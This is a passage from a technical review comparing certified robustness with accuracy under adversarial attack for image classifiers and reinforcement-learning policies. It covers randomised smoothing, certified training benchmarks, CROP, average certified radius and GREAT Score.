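| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80 → 94.00 | 93.90 → 93.25 | 93.68 → 93.55 | 93.90 → 93.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99 → 55.99 | 57.11 → 60.94 | 63.61 → 64.44 | 64.41 → 64.54 |
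| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28 → 35.35 | 32.59 → 34.41 | 35.34 → 34.96 | 35.41 → 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82 → 21.60 | 22.14 → 22.20 | 20.96 → 28.86 | 27.73 → 30.67 |

Six of the 23 untied pairs change order. Most of these pairs differ by a few tenths of a point at the larger budgets, where IBP, the oldest of the four methods, now comes first. The change on TinyImageNet is much larger, with SABR going from 1.2 points behind CROWN-IBP to 6.7 points ahead. Not all of the change comes from tuning, because the two studies used different verifiers, and Kaulen and colleagues allowed only 300 seconds per image on MNIST.

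Both studies also tuned on the test set, as most work in this field does. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images for CIFAR-10, the resulting fronts were almost always worse, so published certified accuracies are probably too high. The largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds was half a point, so smaller differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

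Kaulen and colleagues left accuracy under attack out of their fronts but included it in a side experiment. They retrained published configurations of the four methods and certified the resulting networks with CROWN alone, without branch and bound. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Method | Accuracy under attack | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 68.76 | 50.09 |
| SABR | 64.06 | 46.29 |
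| CROWN-IBP | 57.82 | 53.97 |
| IBP | 57.50 | 53.21 |

Four of the six pairs are discordant. With the complete verifier in *CTBench*, the same four methods at the same budget had no discordant pairs. Networks trained with the blended losses need more branch and bound to verify, so MTL-IBP and SABR rank behind the two older methods under a low-compute verifier. Even within one method, the best configuration can depend on which verifier is used. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the low-compute and complete verifiers was only 0.33, where 1 means identical orders.

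Kaulen and colleagues nevertheless want certified training to be designed to produce networks that are quick to verify, because complete verification took more than 1,300 hours for MTL-IBP's front at 2/255 alone. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged. For ranking methods, shortening a complete verifier's time limit looks safer than switching to CROWN alone.

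## Certificates for noise-averaged classifiers and policies

The verifiers discussed so far work through a network unit by unit, which limits the size of network they can handle. Randomised smoothing avoids this limit because it only needs the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier from the network and certifies the new classifier. The third paper that the 2022 survey cites for its ranking claim uses such certificates, which are comparable with accuracy under attack only under certain conditions.

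### How the radius is computed

Take an ordinary network f, called the base network. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on the result, repeats this with fresh noise many times, and returns the class that f gave most often. Let p be the probability that f gives this class on a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, g returns the same class everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

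R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution function.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that, for any f, moving the image by a distance t lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most t/σ. The class keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(p) is positive, so an attacker has to move the image by at least σΦ⁻¹(p) to change the result.

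Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound from a sample. Suppose f gives the same class on 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius with σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the bound on p is 0.99993, so this sample size limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example.

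This formula treats all the other classes as a single rival. A second version uses the runner-up's probability as well:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the top class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.20, the first formula gives no certified radius, while the second gives a radius of 0.09 at σ = 0.25. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the difference matters most at high noise levels, where the votes are spread over more classes. Two papers using different formulas can therefore report different certified accuracies for the same smoothed classifier.

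### The attack has to target the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies to g and gives no information about the base network f. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.25 × √3,072 = 13.9, and practically never by less than 13. Almost none of the noisy copies fall within the example's certified radius of 0.57. f could therefore misclassify every point within that radius, including the original image, without affecting the certificate.

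The inequality C ≤ R ≤ P is therefore guaranteed only if both accuracies are measured on g. If an experimenter attacks f and scores the results on f, the accuracy under attack can be far below the certified accuracy of g without contradiction. If the experimenter designs the perturbations for f but scores them on g, the inequality still holds, because any perturbation within the budget that fools g is a real failure of g. The bound may be loose, though, because the attack targeted f.

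Salman and colleagues designed an attack for g itself. At each step, it draws m noisy copies of the current image, averages the probabilities that f gives the correct class, and moves the image in the direction that increases

−log(average probability of the correct class).

An earlier attack had instead increased the average of −log(probability), and it worked poorly. To see why the order of averaging and taking the log matters, suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies. The correct class has probabilities 0.9 and 0.0001 at one candidate point, and 0.4 and 0.4 at another. The second point is better for the attacker, because f misclassifies both copies there and only one at the first. The new objective is also higher at the second point, 0.92 against 0.80. The old objective is higher at the first, 4.66 against 0.92, because a single extremely confident error dominates the average.

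The attack grew stronger as m increased, but Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain beyond 128 noisy copies per step. With only one copy, it did worse than ordinary PGD on the base network. Accuracy under attack also depends on how many votes g takes. With few votes, g often abstains because no class has a clear enough majority, and abstentions count as errors. If the certificates use 100,000 votes and the test under attack uses far fewer, accuracy under attack could even fall below certified accuracy.

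Salman and colleagues also trained networks on the adversarial examples that this attack produces. On CIFAR-10, without extra training data, their best certified accuracy was 58% at a radius of 0.5 and 38% at 1.0, compared with 43% and 22% for earlier classifiers trained only on noisy images. With extra data, their best figures rose to 63% and 40%. Their certified accuracies were also higher than the earlier classifiers' accuracies under the same attack. The comparison is therefore resolved in the sense used for deterministic verifiers, up to the confidence level of the certificates, and certified accuracy and accuracy under attack rank the two groups of classifiers in the same order.

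They also tried ordinary adversarial training on f before smoothing it. This made f fairly robust under attack, but the smoothed classifier had noticeably lower certified accuracy than one trained with the adapted attack. The ranking of base networks by accuracy under PGD is therefore a poor guide to how their smoothed versions will rank by certified accuracy.

### Certified rewards in reinforcement learning

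The survey's third citation, *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), is about reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It certifies policies based on Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The attacker can change what the policy observes at every time step, by up to a given ℓ2 distance.

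CROP certifies individual actions and the total reward of a game. For each action, it averages the network's estimates over Gaussian noise and gives a radius within which the chosen action cannot change. For the total reward, it gives a lower bound. To compute the strictest version of this bound, CROP uses the radii to list every action that an attacker could cause at each step, follows all the resulting sequences in a search tree, and takes the lowest total.

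Wu and colleagues covered nine training methods, including ordinary training, training with noise, adversarial training and several methods that penalise instability. They used two Atari games (Freeway and Pong), a pole-balancing task and a driving simulation. On the Atari games, they attacked the noise-averaged policies with 10 steps of PGD in the ℓ2 norm, so the certificates and the attacks apply to the same policies and use the same norm.

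On Freeway, RadialRL ranks first under the strictest reward bound, followed by two versions of SA-MDP, then adversarial training and training with noise. On Pong, one version of SA-MDP ranks first, ahead of RadialRL and the other version, and the remaining methods have no clear order. RadialRL's good certificates are less surprising because it trains on an upper bound of the worst-case loss, which makes it more like certified training than an empirical defence.

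The attacked rewards never fell below the certified ones, and for the strictest bound the two were equal over a wide range of budgets. Where they are equal for two policies, both measurements must rank the policies in the same order. Wu and colleagues also say that their certificates for single actions largely match the robustness observed in earlier papers. But they found that some methods earned the same reward under attack while their certified rewards differed greatly. These methods tie under attack, so they neither support nor contradict consistent ranking. Wu and colleagues plot the attacked rewards as curves, report no rank correlation, and describe the attacks as only a demonstration.

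The certified order also depends on the noise level σ. On Freeway, RadialRL has the largest certified radius for actions at every noise level up to σ = 1.0, where its radius peaks at about 1.6. The radii of the two SA-MDP versions keep growing up to σ = 4.0 and exceed 2.0, so RadialRL is no longer first if each method uses its best noise level.

Lower and upper bounds work the same way for classifiers as for rewards, but most of the evidence about rewards does not carry over. The strictest bound covers one game from one starting position, and Wu and colleagues ran the attack on it once, whereas an accuracy averages over hundreds of images or more. Changing an action may not affect the reward, or it may lose the game many steps later, while every misclassified image counts the same. Pong rewards are also whole points, so ties are common. CROP is reasonable evidence that the best-certified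 policies in two games also do well under a short attack, but it is weak evidence for a claim about image classifiers, most of which the survey verified without smoothing.

### Mismatched norms

*KAN-Robust-Bench* shows that the two rankings can disagree badly when the certificate and the attack use different norms. It reports ℓ2 certificates for smoothed Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, but its PGD attack uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack uses gradients from the base network, and the benchmark scores the perturbed images on the smoothed one. The table shows three architectures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The PGD columns are for 50 steps, and the last of them is for separate, unsmoothed networks trained adversarially.

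| Dataset, architecture | Smoothed: certified at ℓ2 radius 8/255 | Smoothed: ℓ∞ PGD | Adversarially trained: ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PoolKANNeXt | 79.78 | 11.52 | 54.61 |
| CIFAR-10, KAN-Mixers | 65.46 | 25.41 | 41.38 |
| CIFAR-10, KANICE | 59.01 | 34.83 | 37.99 |
| SVHN, PoolKANNeXt | 92.05 | 43.30 | 63.03 |
| SVHN, KANICE | 91.93 | 51.46 | 51.00 |
| SVHN, KAN-Mixers | 90.03 | 56.22 | 68.90 |

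On both datasets, ranking the three smoothed networks by accuracy under PGD exactly reverses their order by certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is also far above accuracy under attack, which would be impossible if both used the same budget. For these images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74 (√3,072 × 8/255), while the certified ℓ2 radius is only 0.031. The two columns for the smoothed networks therefore cover different sets of perturbations, and neither accuracy bounds the other.

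Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, which covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. This conversion allows a fair comparison with accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255, as long as the attack targets the same smoothed classifier. The certified figure probably understates ℓ∞ robustness, because the ℓ2 ball also includes many changes that exceed the ℓ∞ limit.

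*KAN-Robust-Bench* also includes an ℓ2 attack, Carlini-Wagner. Three of the six pairs of smoothed networks match the certified order under this attack, compared with none under ℓ∞ PGD. This is still not a like-for-like comparison, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget.

Another problem is that the benchmark computes each certificate from only 64 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.25. Even if all 64 votes agree, the largest radius one can certify with 99.9% confidence is 0.32, but the benchmark reports mean radii between 0.46 and 1.18. Its formula appears to use the observed vote shares directly, with no allowance for sampling error, so the certified accuracies are better read as estimates than as guarantees.

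### One radius, several noise levels, or an average

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the noise-averaged classifier g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It corresponds to accuracy under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of r. Many papers on smoothing instead rank methods by average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero.

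*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares seven training methods on CIFAR-10. The table below shows the results for σ = 0.5, and its last row gives Kendall's tau between each column's ranking and the ranking by average radius.

| Training method | Average radius | Certified at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
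| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| Tau with average radius | | −0.81 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

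The average certified radius ranks the defences in the same order as certified accuracy at radius 1.5, and in nearly the opposite order to accuracy on unaltered images. Its ranking will therefore probably differ from one based on accuracy under attack at a small budget, even if every certificate is tight and the attack is perfect.

Sun and colleagues explain that easy images dominate the average radius. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an image adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on an image that the classifier gets wrong. To test how far easy images could raise the average, they designed a training method that discards hard images and concentrates on easy ones. It achieved the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tried, but at σ = 0.5 its accuracy on unaltered images was 9 percentage points lower than that of training with noise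 alone.

They also give an extreme example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the first class, while the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Each classifier's average radius depends on the number of noisy copies used for certification.

| Noisy copies per image | Always the first class | 90% of votes right on every image |
|---|---|---|
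| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the trivial classifier stays ahead. Its average radius grows without limit because its votes are always unanimous. With 100,000 copies, its average radius is about 1.9 and the other classifier's is about 1.3. But with that many copies and a budget of 1.0, the other classifier is certified on every image, while the trivial one misclassifies half of them even without an attack. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack would both rank this pair correctly, but average radius ranks it in the wrong order.

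Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found that seven claimed the best results based on average radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius. They accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. They suggest replacing average radius with either the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius or the full distribution of p.

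Changing the noise level alone can also change the order. At a radius of 0.75, CAT-RS has a certified accuracy of 48.2% with σ = 0.25 and 44.6% with σ = 0.5. At a radius of 1.0, it has 0% and 38.5%. The zero arises because certification with 100,000 sampled copies of an image cannot give a radius above 3.8σ, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25. Many of those images may well be safe at 1.0, so the zero resembles a verifier's timeout, and an attack would probably show a smaller gap between the two noise levels. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that average radius also depends on σ, rising up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then falling. A shared noise level may therefore be closer to the best setting for one method than for another.

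### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, made one of the few direct comparisons between a ranking presented as certified and a ranking under attack on large public models. They took 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, which ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their own score needs no attack. A generative model produces 500 images, the network classifies each one, and the score is the average of

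√(π/2) × (probability of the correct class − highest probability of any other class),

with zero for misclassified images. If a network gives the correct class 0.8 and the next class 0.1, the image contributes 1.25 × 0.7 = 0.88. Computing this took less than 0.04 seconds per image, while AutoAttack took between 4 and 61 seconds.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's tau.

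| Rankings compared | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| RobustBench and AutoAttack on the generated images | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Recalculating the first figure from the published scores gives about 0.62 instead. Kendall's tau between GREAT Score and RobustBench, calculated from the same scores, is 0.47 before calibration and 0.74 after it. The last row compares AutoAttack with itself on two sets of images, and by that standard a correlation of 0.69 is high.

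However, the calibration uses an attack. Li, Chen and Ho ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the generated images and rescaled the networks' outputs so that the ranking by GREAT Score matched the ranking by attack distance as closely as possible. They tried four ways of converting the outputs to values between 0 and 1, which gave correlations with RobustBench of −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90, and kept the best. A score fitted to one attack on these 17 networks is likely to agree with another attack on the same networks, so the uncalibrated correlation is the fairer test.

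The score is also not a valid certificate for these networks. Li, Chen and Ho present it as a lower bound on the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their proof relies on the fact, also used in randomised smoothing, that averaging a function over Gaussian noise limits how quickly it can change. But the noise here goes into the generative model, which turns random numbers into images, while the attacker changes the pixels of the finished image. The averaging therefore doesn't limit how sharply the network responds to changes in those pixels.

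GREAT Score can exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose a network classifies every generated image correctly, but each image has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01. Multiplying all the network's class scores by a positive constant changes none of its decisions, so the distance stays at 0.01. As the constant grows, however, the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and GREAT Score approaches 1.25. In the published results, the scores stay below the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, but this isn't guaranteed for other networks.

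The correlations therefore show that confident networks on RobustBench tend to do well under AutoAttack, which may be useful for quick screening, but they are not evidence that certified and attacked rankings agree. Li, Chen and Ho also report a correlation of 0.8 on five ImageNet networks, but they compared their ℓ2 score with accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack because RobustBench had no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet.
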